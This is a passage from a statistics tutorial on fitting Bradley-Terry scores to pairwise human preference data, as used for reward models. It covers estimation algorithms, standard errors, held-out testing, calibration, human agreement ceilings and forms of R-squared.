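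Hunter suggests giving each individual a tiny fraction of a win against every other, but notes that the effect on the estimates was unknown. These fractions can add up when there are many responses. With 100 responses, adding a hundredth of a win in each direction for every pair gives each response almost one extra win and one extra loss, about as much as Newman's fictitious comparisons add.

### Fitting the scores by computer

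Because the problem is convex, every sound algorithm arrives at the same scores, and the choice between algorithms only affects speed and convenience.

For 100 responses, the easiest option is ordinary logistic regression, which *Bradley-Terry Models in R* describes as part of a wider family of standard models. The data have one row per comparison and one column per response. Each row has 1 for the response shown first, −1 for the response shown second and 0 elsewhere, and the outcome is 1 if the first response won. The coefficients are the scores. Many packages offer a ridge penalty, and some apply one by default, so the settings are worth checking.

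The regression should normally have no constant term, but including one is an easy way to correct for position bias. The constant measures the advantage of being shown first, just as it measures home-field advantage in Hunter's sports examples. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where the second response won 53% of the decided tasks, it would be around −0.13 logits.

The classic specialized method is the MM algorithm, short for minorization–maximization. Zermelo published the same iteration in 1929, and Hunter showed that it belongs to this general class. It works with each response's strength, v = exp(s), and proceeds as follows:

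1. Set every strength to 1.
2. For each response, divide its total wins by Σ n(i, j) / (v(i) + v(j)), where the sum runs over its opponents. The result is its new strength.
3. Repeat step 2 until the strengths stop changing.
4. Take logarithms and subtract their average to get the scores.

The log-likelihood is hard to maximize directly because it contains terms of the form −log(v(i) + v(j)), which tie the strengths together. The algorithm replaces each of these curves with a straight line that touches it at the current strengths and lies below it everywhere else. Each response's best strength under this simplified function can then be found separately, with a simple division. The simplified function never exceeds the log-likelihood and equals it at the current strengths, so increasing the simplified function can't lower the log-likelihood.

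In the three-response example, the first pass gives A a strength of 16 / (10/2 + 10/2) = 1.6. B gets 1.1 and C gets 0.3. After centering, the scores develop like this:

| Pass | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.31 | −0.99 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.29 | −1.14 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.24 | −1.17 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 | −1.19 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −1.20 |

Newman rearranged the same equations into a faster update:

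new v(i) = [Σ w(i, j) v(j) / (v(i) + v(j))] / [Σ w(j, i) / (v(i) + v(j))]

The new iteration updates the three responses in turn and reaches the same scores, to two decimals, in three passes. In Newman's simulations with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, the older iteration needed 1,270 passes on average and the new one needed 12. With the logistic prior, the difference was smaller, at 1,560 passes against 185. On real data without a prior or ties, the new iteration was 3.4 to 41 times faster. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends the idea to rankings of several items at once and reports that the extended method needed 5 to 400 times fewer iterations.

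*Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) shows that the MM algorithm can converge slowly even with a prior, and arbitrarily slowly as the prior gets weaker. A program that stops when the scores barely change between iterations may then stop too early, so it is safer to check that expected and actual wins agree, after accounting for the prior.

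Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the likelihood, takes fewer steps, but each requires more computation, which grows with the cube of the number of responses. Newman considers it typically the fastest method for small problems, although Hunter found that it needed safeguards against steps that made the fit worse. On rankings of 83 drivers, Hunter's MM algorithm took 26 steps and 0.22 million arithmetic operations, while the safeguarded Newton method took 10 steps and 14.45 million. A modern computer can do either almost instantly, but speed matters for thousands of items or repeated fits.

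### Rank Centrality

Negahban and colleagues introduced Rank Centrality, which ranks responses using a random walk on the comparison graph instead of maximizing the likelihood. The walk tends to move from losers to winners, and the responses where it spends the most time rank highest.

1. For each compared pair, calculate the share of comparisons that each response won.
2. Find the largest number of different opponents that any response has, and call it d.
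3. Set the probability of moving from i to j to the share of their comparisons that j won, divided by d. With the remaining probability, the walker stays at i.
4. Apply these moves repeatedly until the probability of being at each response stops changing.
5. Take the logarithms of the final probabilities and center them to get scores.

In the three-response example, d = 2. From A, the walker moves to B with probability 0.3/2 = 0.15 and to C with probability 0.1/2 = 0.05, and stays with probability 0.80. From B, it moves to A with probability 0.35 and to C with probability 0.10. From C, it moves to A with probability 0.45 and to B with probability 0.40. In the long run, the walker spends 65% of the time at A, 28% at B and 7% at C. The scores are 1.02, 0.18 and −1.19, almost the same as those from maximum likelihood.

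To see why this agreement holds, suppose the observed shares equal the true Bradley-Terry probabilities and the walker's time at each response is proportional to its strength. The flow from i to j then equals the flow from j to i, and both are proportional to v(i) × v(j) / (v(i) + v(j)). Since the flows cancel for every pair, the share of time the walker spends at each response doesn't change.

With real data, the shares are noisy. In simulations by Negahban and colleagues with up to dozens of judgments per pair, Rank Centrality was about as accurate as maximum likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that, when the range of scores is limited, both methods identify the top items from random pairs with the fewest possible comparisons, up to a constant factor.

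The running case is less favorable because people judged most compared pairs only once. The walker never leaves an undefeated response, so the plain method fails on the same data as maximum likelihood. Negahban and colleagues suggest adding a small number ε to each response's win count in every compared pair, with ε = 1 as a reasonable default. A single win then counts as a 2/3 share instead of a full one, which lets the walker leave undefeated responses but also compresses the scores. When every pair has one judgment, a true gap of 1 logit shrinks to about 0.3. The order of the responses may still be good, but the predicted win rates would be much too close to 50%.

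The basic method also gives a pair with one judgment as much weight as a pair with twenty. Chen (2023) points out in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* that maximum likelihood works as long as the gaps between compared items are moderate, whereas the spectral method (another name for Rank Centrality) may perform poorly if the overall range of scores is large.

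Penalized maximum likelihood is the better choice for a few hundred responses with sparse judgments. Rank Centrality suits large collections with repeated judgments of each pair, where an analyst mainly needs an order or a starting point for a likelihood fit. Rank Centrality also remains a common baseline. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which concerns preferences from AI systems instead of people, compares its method with both Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood.

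### Standard errors from the comparison graph

The curvature of the log-likelihood determines how precisely the data pin down the scores. If the likelihood falls steeply when two scores move apart, their gap is well determined. Each compared pair contributes curvature equal to

c(i, j) = n(i, j) P(i, j) (1 − P(i, j))

An evenly matched comparison contributes 0.25, one with a gap of 1 logit contributes 0.20, and one with a gap of 3 logits contributes 0.05. People nearly always give the same answer to a lopsided pair, so the answer provides little information about the exact gap.

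With these weights, the comparison graph is like an electrical circuit. Each line between two responses is a wire with conductance c(i, j), and the resistance between any two responses is approximately the variance of the estimated gap between their scores. Chen uses this correspondence to show that, with enough data, maximum likelihood comes close to the best precision any unbiased method could achieve.

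In the three-response example, the conductances are 2.11 for A–B, 1.61 for B–C and 0.89 for A–C. Current can flow from A to B directly or through C. The route through C has a conductance of 1 / (1/0.89 + 1/1.61) ≈ 0.57, so the total is 2.68. The variance of the estimated gap between A and B is 1/2.68 ≈ 0.37, and its standard error is 0.61. The ten direct comparisons alone would give a standard error of 0.69, so the comparisons with C make the estimate more precise.

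| Gap | Estimate (logits) | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.84 | 0.61 | −0.36 to 2.04 |
| B − C | 1.38 | 0.67 | 0.06 to 2.69 |
| A − C | 2.22 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 3.68 |

Thirty comparisons are enough to place A above C with some confidence, but they don't settle whether A is better than B.

For larger sets, software puts the weights into a matrix. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one response's weights, and each off-diagonal entry is −c(i, j). The software fixes the average score at zero before inverting the matrix, which has no ordinary inverse without that constraint. The variance of the gap between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. Ignoring the covariance would give a standard error of 0.53 for A − B, which is too small.

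Setting one response's score to zero, instead of the average score, can make the standard errors misleading. Hunter set the driver A. Cameron's score to zero, though Cameron had entered only one race. M. Martin had entered 36 races but still had a standard error of 1.05, because that figure is for the difference between the two drivers' scores and includes the large uncertainty about Cameron.

In the running case, a random comparison contributes a weight of about 0.18 on average, which gives each response a total weight of about 1.8. If the opponents' scores were known, the standard error of a score would be 1/√1.8 ≈ 0.75 logits. Because the opponents' scores are also estimated, the standard error is closer to 0.8. That is nearly as large as the spread of the true scores, so the fitted scores will put many neighboring responses in the wrong order.

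These figures are approximations for large samples. Hunter warns against reading them as the true standard deviation of the estimates, since an estimate has some chance of being infinite. The same problem affects the bootstrap, in which an analyst repeatedly simulates new answers from the fitted model, refits the scores and measures how much they vary. In the running case, nearly every simulated data set would contain an undefeated or winless response, whose estimated score would be infinite.

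A ridge penalty makes both approaches workable. For the formula, the analyst adds λ to each diagonal entry of the matrix before inverting it. With λ = 1, the uncertainty of a typical score in the running example falls to about 0.6 logits. Part of that precision comes from assuming that the scores have a spread of 1 logit, so the error bars are only as trustworthy as that assumption. They also rely on the answers being independent. If many answers come from the same rankings or the same few annotators, it is safer to bootstrap by resampling whole rankings, or all of an annotator's answers together, from the original data.

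## Testing the fit on held-out comparisons

In the running case, the fit estimates 100 scores from only 500 answers, so it partly fits the noise in those answers. Checking the scores against the same 500 answers would overstate how well they predict new ones. Analysts therefore set some comparisons aside before fitting and use them only for testing. What the test measures depends on how much these held-out comparisons share with the training data.

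### What each split tests

| Split by | What is new in the test | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The answer | Data in which nobody judged a pair twice |
| Pair | The pairing of two known responses | Per-response scores |
| Response | Both responses | Neural reward models that score new responses to known prompts |
| Prompt | The prompt and its responses | Most neural reward models |
| Annotator | The person | Checking whether scores hold for other people |

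A split by pair is the right test for per-response scores, as long as every response keeps some training comparisons.

Splitting by response wastes comparisons. If an analyst holds out 20 of the 100 responses, about 64% of the random comparisons pair two training responses and 4% pair two test responses. The other 32% pair one of each and can't be used in either set. Only about 20 of the 500 comparisons would be left for testing.

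Developers usually want to know how well a neural reward model will predict preferences on new prompts, so all comparisons for a prompt should be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model may already have been trained on one of the responses in a test pair, or on other responses to the same prompt.

A split by annotator, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, tests whether the scores carry over to new people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also tested each model only on people left out of its training. Its 87 participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries, in which one answer used stored personal information and the other didn't. Because people judged only their own queries, this split also kept the prompts separate. When several people judge the same pairs, a split by annotator leaves those pairs in both the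 training and test sets, so testing on new people and new prompts together requires holding out both.

### How repeated pairs leak

Suppose people judged each of 250 pairs twice, making 500 comparisons, and the analyst picks 100 of them at random for testing. For each test comparison, the other judgment of the same pair has a 400 in 499 chance, or about 80%, of being in the training data.

A model that only memorizes the training answer for each pair, and guesses when it has none, can beat chance this way. With a spread of 1 logit, two people agree on a random pair about 64% of the time, so the model's expected accuracy is 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 61%. If the same consistent judge gave both answers, the expected accuracy would be 90%. Splitting by pair puts both judgments on the same side, so the model has to guess on every held-out pair and its expected accuracy falls to 50%.

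Data from language models can contain many more repeats. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to choose between the teaching scenarios in each of 10,296 pairs, ten times per pair. If the individual answers were split 80/20, each test answer would have about seven answers to the same question in the training data. Autenrieth reports that the fitted scores matched 92.79% of the observed preferences. Autenrieth uses this figure to measure how coherent the choices were, and it shouldn't be read as accuracy on unseen pairs.

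Keeping all comparisons of the same pair on one side of the split has no drawback. Splitting by comparison would do little harm in the running case, though, because only about 24 of the 500 comparisons repeat an earlier pair.

Test data can also leak through the analyst's choices. If an analyst tries ten values of the ridge penalty λ and reports the best held-out accuracy, that figure is slightly too high, because the test comparisons helped to choose λ. It is cleaner to choose λ using a second split within the training data, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. It also used only data from the training participants to list the reward model's features, because a language model wrote that list after seeing which answers people preferred.

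### Accuracy, log loss and Brier score

For each held-out comparison, let q be the predicted probability of the response that actually won. Three common measures summarize these values:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons with q above 0.5. An exact 0.5 counts as half.
- Log loss is the average of −log q, using natural logarithms.
- The Brier score is the average of (1 − q)². Some authors add the same term for the losing response, which doubles it.

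Higher is better for accuracy and lower is better for the other two. The earlier three-response example gave predicted win rates of about 0.7 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.9 for A over C. Suppose people then make five new comparisons:

| Result | q | Correct? | −log q | (1 − q)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.7 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| B beats A | 0.3 | No | 1.20 | 0.49 |
| B beats C | 0.8 | Yes | 0.22 | 0.04 |
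| A beats C | 0.9 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A beats C | 0.9 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 80% | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Predicting 50% every time would give a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. If the analyst doubled all three scores, accuracy would stay at 80%, but the log loss would rise to 0.42 and the Brier score to 0.15, because the one wrong prediction would be more confident. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A result with a predicted probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the total log loss, while no single comparison can add more than 1 to the Brier total. A few careless answers on easy pairs can therefore dominate the log loss.

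Even the true scores would not bring the log loss or the Brier score to zero, because the answers are noisy. In the running case, the true scores would have a log loss of about 0.54 and a Brier score of about 0.18. Some of the R-squared measures come from converting these two measures into a share of variance explained.

### Calibration

Predictions are calibrated if responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. To check this, the analyst groups held-out comparisons by the favorite's predicted win rate and calculates how often the favorite won. Plotting one against the other gives a calibration curve, which follows the diagonal if the predictions are calibrated. Here is an invented example with 1,000 comparisons:

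| Comparisons | Average prediction | Favorite won | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55% | 54% | 1 point |
| 350 | 67% | 63% | 4 points |
| 250 | 82% | 74% | 8 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by group size, which here is 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.8 points. It depends on how the analyst groups the comparisons, and small groups produce gaps by chance. With 250 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so a gap of 8 is unlikely to be due to chance.

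The favorites win less often than predicted in every group, so the scores are too far apart. Multiplying all the scores by 0.7 would change the predictions to about 53%, 62% and 74%, close to the observed rates. The analyst should estimate that factor on one part of the held-out data and check it on another.

Measured calibration also depends on whether the test uses probabilities or wins and losses. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted scores to language models using preferences derived from a reward model. The predictions had a calibration error of 0.01 to 0.03 when compared with the reward model's win probabilities. The error rose to between 0.07 and 0.16 when the researchers rounded each probability to a win or loss, because a 60% favorite then counted as a certain winner.

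Majority votes exaggerate the gaps between scores and would also make well-calibrated predictions look underconfident. Calibration tests should therefore use individual answers if the scores are meant to predict them.

### The margin of error

If the test comparisons are independent, the standard error of an accuracy a measured on n of them is √(a(1 − a)/n). For 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy of 70%, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.45 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or about 3 points.

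| Test comparisons | 95% interval at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 300 | ±5.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points |

Many published tests are near the top of this table. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people's preferences matched an automatic measure of answer quality in 41 of 57 comparisons, or 72%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 82%. The researchers left out another 39 pairs that people had called equally good.

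Holding out 100 comparisons in the running case would therefore give a very imprecise result. Five-fold cross-validation instead tests on all 500 comparisons, using each one once. The analyst divides them into five groups and fits the scores five times, each time leaving out one group and testing the fit on it. This narrows the interval to about ±4 points. The result is slightly pessimistic because each fit learns from only 400 comparisons.

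When several test pairs share a prompt, their results tend to be correlated, so the formula gives too narrow an interval. Suppose 1,000 comparisons come from 100 prompts, with ten each, and the correlation within a prompt is 0.1. They then provide only as much information as about 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 530 independent comparisons, and the interval widens from ±2.8 to ±3.9 points. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts accounts for this automatically. Li and colleagues resampled whole questions to estimate the uncertainty of their rankings.

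Comparing two models on the same test pairs is more precise than comparing their separate intervals. Suppose the models score 72% and 70% on 1,000 pairs. On 60 pairs only the first model is right, and on 40 only the second is. The other 900 pairs don't affect the difference in accuracy. The standard error of that difference is about √100 / 1,000, or 1 point, which gives an interval of 2 ± 2 points. With separate test sets of the same size, the interval would be 2 ± 4 points.

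### The accuracy ceiling

Even perfect scores can't predict every answer. If a fraction p of people prefer A to B, a model does best by always picking the more popular response, which is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The accuracy ceiling is the average of this probability over the test pairs.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the larger probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−|g|)), where g is the true gap between the scores. If the scores are normally distributed with spread s, the gap between two random responses is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation s√2. Averaging the formula over that distribution gives the ceiling, and a similar average gives the rate at which two people agree:

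| Spread (logits) | Accuracy ceiling | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 55% |
| 1 | 72–73% | 64% |
| 2 | 83% | 76% |
| 3 | 88% | 83% |

These are approximations that come from numerical averaging, not from a published measurement, and they assume random pairs and normally distributed scores.

In the running example, a similar approximation suggests that the scores fitted to 500 judgments should predict new comparisons with about 67% accuracy. Guessing would give 50% and perfect scores only about 73%, so the fit achieves roughly three-quarters of the possible improvement over guessing.

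Published accuracies are also easier to interpret relative to chance and the rater ceiling. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on professional designers' preferences between generated designs. It reached 61.1% accuracy, which they describe as approaching a single-rater ceiling of 74.1%. That is slightly less than half of the way from chance (50%) to the ceiling.

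The ceiling depends on who makes the choices. A language model that nearly always makes the same choice when a comparison is repeated leaves little noise, so its ceiling is close to 100%. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted one score per item to choices made by seven language models and required a held-out accuracy of at least 85%. All 28 fits passed, with an average accuracy of 94.4%. No fit to the human answers in the running case could meet that requirement, because their ceiling is below 85%.

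### Dropping close pairs

Making the test easier can raise accuracy without changing the model. In the running case, half of all random pairs have a true gap of more than 0.95 logits. Testing only on those pairs would raise the ceiling from about 73% to 84%, and the accuracy of the same fitted scores from about 67% to 80%.

Analysts don't know the true gaps, but leaving out ties, slight preferences or pairs that annotators disagreed on has a similar effect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 673 preferences with a winner but tested only on the 291 strong ones, because people were more consistent about those. When ten participants judged some of their pairs again after three days, they picked the same response in 73.9% of cases if they had first called it "much better" and in 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". The model's 72.8% accuracy on the strong preferences would presumably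 have been lower on all 673. Comparing it with a language-model judge, which scored 59.6%, is fairer because both were given the same task.

Selecting harder pairs lowers the measured fit. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the rank correlation between human scores and those of a small Llama model was 0.431 on all 500 examples but 0.250 on the 60% with the most human disagreement. Liu and colleagues report that one Skywork reward model was 97.8% accurate on RewardBench but 79.8% accurate on a benchmark of real human preferences. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the pairs were selected and what share of comparisons was left out.

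### How often people agree

Agreement between people shows how noisy the answers are. Agreement rates vary with the material, the people and how ties are treated. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, and *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) had three annotators compare the same 400 pairs of images. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalyzed MultiPref and MT-Bench. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts judged overlapping sets of pairs.

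| People compared | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators and researchers, 2020 | Reddit summaries | 72%, or 77% for the majority of three annotators |
| Two experts, 2026 | Research reports | 71.4% |
| Two annotators, 2026 | Persuasive arguments | 56.0% |
| Two annotators, 2026 | Generated images | 83.8% when both chose a side |
| Two experts, 2026 analysis | MultiPref | 49.9%, with a tie as a separate answer |
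| Authors and experts, 2026 analysis | MT-Bench | 69.5%, with a tie as a separate answer |
| The same person twice, 2026 | Answers to their own queries | 68.0% |

The recent figures don't suggest that people have come to agree more since 2020, but differences in method make any trend hard to see.

Ties account for much of the variation. The image study's 83.8% leaves out every pair that either annotator called a tie. With ties included, its chance-corrected agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If there were no ties and the two answers were equally common, 83.8% would be about 0.68 on the same scale. Disagreement in MultiPref also includes cases where one expert chose a side and the other chose a tie.

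The MT-Bench figure covers 246 pairs on which the authors and the experts were each unanimous. The two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of these pairs, and most of their other disagreements involved ties. On the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where crowdworkers and experts were each unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats that rate as a lower bound, since unanimous pairs are probably easier than the rest.

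### From agreement to the ceiling

A model can usually predict people's preferences more accurately than two annotators agree with each other, though that agreement rate is often treated as the highest accuracy a model could reach. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B. A model that always picks A will match a random person's answer 73% of the time, but two random people will both pick A or both pick B only 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 61% of the time. The model does better because it always picks the majority's choice, while a random person picks the other option 27% of the time.

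A short derivation makes the relationship exact. Let u be the majority's lead on a pair, such as 0.46 for a split of 73 to 27. The best model is right with probability (1 + u)/2, and two people agree with probability (1 + u²)/2. Since u lies between 0 and 1, u² is never larger than u, so agreement can't exceed the ceiling. Averaging over many pairs gives a range:

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

where A is the average agreement and C is the accuracy ceiling. The ceiling equals A if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and it reaches the upper limit if the majority has the same lead on every pair.

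For the research reports, where experts agreed 71.4% of the time, the ceiling lies between 71.4% and 82.7%. If the scores were normally distributed, it would be about 79%. A reward model with 75% accuracy on such data could predict an expert's choice better than another typical expert does and still have room to improve. These calculations assume that the answers are independent and that there are no ties or they are broken at random.

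The range applies to predictions of single answers. Majority votes are easier to predict because voting removes some of the noise. In the running example, the ceiling rises from about 73% for one person's answer to 79% for the majority of three. This helps explain a result in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, where two people agreed on the more persuasive argument 56.0% of the time but a language model matched the majority 72.0% of the time. With that level of agreement between people, the upper limit for single answers would be about 67%. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on one randomly chosen answer per MultiPref pair but also tested against the majority, leaving out ties, so its accuracies aren't comparable to a ceiling for single answers.

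Estimating the ceiling directly from a few answers per pair is also risky, because the estimate tends to be too high. Suppose people are evenly split, so the true ceiling is 50%. Three answers always produce a majority of at least two to one, and a quarter of the time they are unanimous, so averaging the majority's share would put the ceiling at 75%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with a related bias in emotion labels. For comparisons, the rate at which two answers agree has no such bias, so it is safer to estimate that rate and calculate the range from it.

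A ceiling is also specific to the group of people who gave the answers. Jha found that three language-model judges agreed with the crowd majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more than with the expert majority, so a judge's score can depend on which group supplied the test answers.

Different people may also disagree for lasting reasons. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how to separate stable differences between people from one person's wavering. They code the two possible answers as +1 and −1 and prove that

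disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = τ/2

where τ is the variance between people's average answers to the same question. If half of all people always choose A and the other half always choose B, two people disagree 50% of the time, but nobody ever changes their mind, so τ is 1. If everyone flips a coin, both rates are 50% and τ is 0. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases, because A wins half the time in both.

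A reward model that is given only the prompt and the responses has an accuracy ceiling of 50% in either case. If tastes are stable, a model that is also given the judge's identity could reach 100%. To find out how much accuracy the judge's identity could add, researchers need to ask some of the judges the same questions again, after enough time for them to forget their answers.

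## Computing and reading R-squared

R-squared is usually the share of the variation in a quantity that a model accounts for. A value of 1 means exact predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than a constant guess. In preference data, the quantity can be the score of each response, the win rate in each pair, or each single answer. The same fit can have an R-squared above 0.99 for win rates and about 0.3 for single answers, so a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity it refers to.

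### Four formulas

| Measure | What the model should account for | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Score R-squared | The true score of each response | (correlation of fitted and true scores)² |
| Win-rate R-squared | The observed win rate in each pair | 1 − Σ n(w − P)² / Σ n(w − 0.5)² |
| Label R-squared, variance form | Each single answer | 1 − Σ (y − P)² / Σ (y − 0.5)² |
| Label R-squared, log-loss form (McFadden's) | Each single answer | 1 − log L(model) / log L(null) |

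Here n is the number of times people judged a pair, w is the share of those judgments that the first response won, and P is the share the model predicts. For a single judgment, y is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. L is the likelihood of all the judgments.

True scores are known only in simulations. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022) calls score R-squared "benchmark reliability" there. With real data, analysts can substitute reference scores from another source. For example, *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) correlated Bradley-Terry scores based on language models' choices with scores based on human annotations. Squaring such a correlation gives a score R-squared, but the reference scores also contain errors.

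The baseline for win rates and single answers is 0.5 because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Standard software usually subtracts the average instead. If the analyst has listed the better response first in every pair, the average already contains much of what the model is supposed to explain, so R-squared comes out too low.

The log-loss form comes from logistic regression and applies here because training a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. *Pseudo-R2D2 prior for high-dimensional ordinal regression* (2025) defines the null model as one in which every coefficient is zero. If the order within each pair is random, this model predicts 50% every time. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), which tested models of people's choices in a game, instead used how often people chose the option on the right overall.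 The difference is small unless people strongly favor one position. With a split of 53% to 47%, the null log loss is 0.691 instead of 0.693.

The variance form of label R-squared equals 1 − (Brier score / 0.25), and McFadden's form equals 1 − (log loss / 0.693). The five new comparisons used earlier to illustrate held-out testing had a Brier score of 0.13 and a log loss of 0.40, which convert to R-squared values of 0.49 and 0.42. Both forms can fall below zero on new data. For example, Liu, Pan and colleagues measured a log loss of 1.04 for a model trained without ties, which corresponds to a McFadden value of −0.5.

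### One fit, several values

In the three-response example, the fitted scores predict win rates within 0.002 of the observed 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The table also shows the effect of doubling all three scores.

| Measure | Fitted scores | Doubled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Score R-squared, if the true scores are 1, 0 and −1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Win-rate R-squared | Above 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Label R-squared, variance form | 0.39 | 0.32 |
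| Label R-squared, log-loss form (McFadden's) | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The squared errors of the predicted win rates sum to less than 0.00001, compared with 0.29 for the baseline, so win-rate R-squared is extremely close to 1.

Single answers are much harder to predict. Thirty guesses of 50% have a total squared error of 30 × 0.25 = 7.5. The fit reduces this to 4.6, so R-squared is 1 − 4.6/7.5 ≈ 0.39. The fit also raises the log-likelihood from −20.79 to −14.36, and the same calculation gives 1 − 14.36/20.79 ≈ 0.31.

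Most of the remaining error is disagreement that no set of scores can predict. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time, a model that predicts exactly 70% still has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 per answer. That is 16% less than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The reduction is 36% at a win rate of 80%, and 64% at 90%. The average of the three is 39%, so the fit explains nearly all the explainable variance in these answers. McFadden's R-squared is lower because log loss falls more slowly as the win rate moves away from 50%. Its reductions at the same win rates are 12%, 28% and 53%, which average 31%.

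Doubling the scores makes the predicted win rates too extreme but doesn't change the scores' correlation with the true scores, so score R-squared stays the same. McFadden's measure, by contrast, falls by almost half. Anyone who wants to use the scores as probabilities therefore also needs a measure based on labels or win rates.

Win-rate R-squared is also the only one of these measures that mainly tests whether the scores describe each pair well. In the earlier variant of this example, A beats B and C 8 times each and B beats C 9 times. The fitted scores and McFadden value are the same as here, but win-rate R-squared is only 0.91, or −3.6 if the baseline is the average win rate instead of 0.5.

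### What perfect scores could reach

Like accuracy, label R-squared has a ceiling below 1. The following values use the same kind of numerical averaging and the same assumptions as the accuracy ceiling.

| Spread (logits) | Ceiling, variance form | Ceiling, McFadden's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A label R-squared of 0.25 would thus be nearly perfect in the running case and poor for responses with a spread of 3 logits.

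If two people agree on a share A of the pairs, the highest possible R-squared in the variance form is 2A − 1, however the scores are distributed. Experts agreed 71.4% of the time on the research reports, so the ceiling there is about 0.43, under the same assumptions as the earlier range for accuracy.

With a suitable ridge penalty, the running case has a score R-squared of roughly 0.6. On new comparisons, the same fit would have a variance-form label R-squared of about 0.16, assuming calibrated probabilities. The ceiling for the label R-squared is 0.27, so the fit reaches about 60% of it, which is close to the score R-squared.

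Win-rate R-squared rises with the number of judgments per pair, even if the scores stay the same. With one judgment, every observed win rate is 0 or 1, so the measure is identical to the variance form of label R-squared. If U is the ceiling for single answers and people judge each pair m times, the ceiling for win rates is

mU / (1 + (m − 1)U)

At a spread of 1 logit, this gives 0.27 for one judgment per pair, 0.53 for three, 0.79 for ten and 0.97 for a hundred. A study that collected ten answers per pair can therefore report a far higher R-squared than one that collected a single answer, even if its model is no better. Autenrieth fitted scores by minimizing the gap between predicted and observed win rates, so an R-squared for that fit would naturally be computed on win rates.

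### Estimating score R-squared without the true scores

Fitting scores separately to two independent sets of judgments makes it possible to estimate how much of the variation in fitted scores comes from the true scores. This share of the variance is called the reliability. If each fitted score equals the true score plus an independent error, the reliability equals the squared correlation between fitted and true scores. If the errors in both sets also have the same variance, the reliability equals the correlation between the two sets of fitted scores. This correlation shouldn't be squared, because both sets contain errors.

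Collecting a second full set of judgments is expensive, so analysts usually split the existing one. The split-half method works as follows:

1. Divide the annotators at random into two groups.
2. Fit scores separately to each group's comparisons.
3. Calculate the correlation, r, between the two sets of scores.
4. Repeat with new random splits, often 100 times, and take the average or median r.
5. Estimate the reliability of the full data as 2r / (1 + r).

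The last step is the Spearman-Brown correction, which adjusts for each half having only half the comparisons. It assumes that doubling the data halves the error variance. If r is 0.45, the corrected reliability is 2r/(1 + r) = 0.90/1.45 ≈ 0.62. In the running example, each half would have only five comparisons per response. Many responses would win or lose all their comparisons, so both fits would need a ridge penalty.

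What counts as error depends on whether the analyst splits the annotators or the individual comparisons. Splitting the annotators counts stable differences in taste between the two groups as error, whereas splitting the comparisons does not, because each annotator's taste is in both halves. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in language models' responses, split its source instances instead of its annotators, so its correlations show how well the results carry over to other material. Each correlation also covered only four numbers, one for each advertisement position, which is very few for estimating a correlation.

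Scale separation reliability (SSR) avoids splitting. It takes the average squared standard error of the scores, MSE, and subtracts it from their observed variance, S²:
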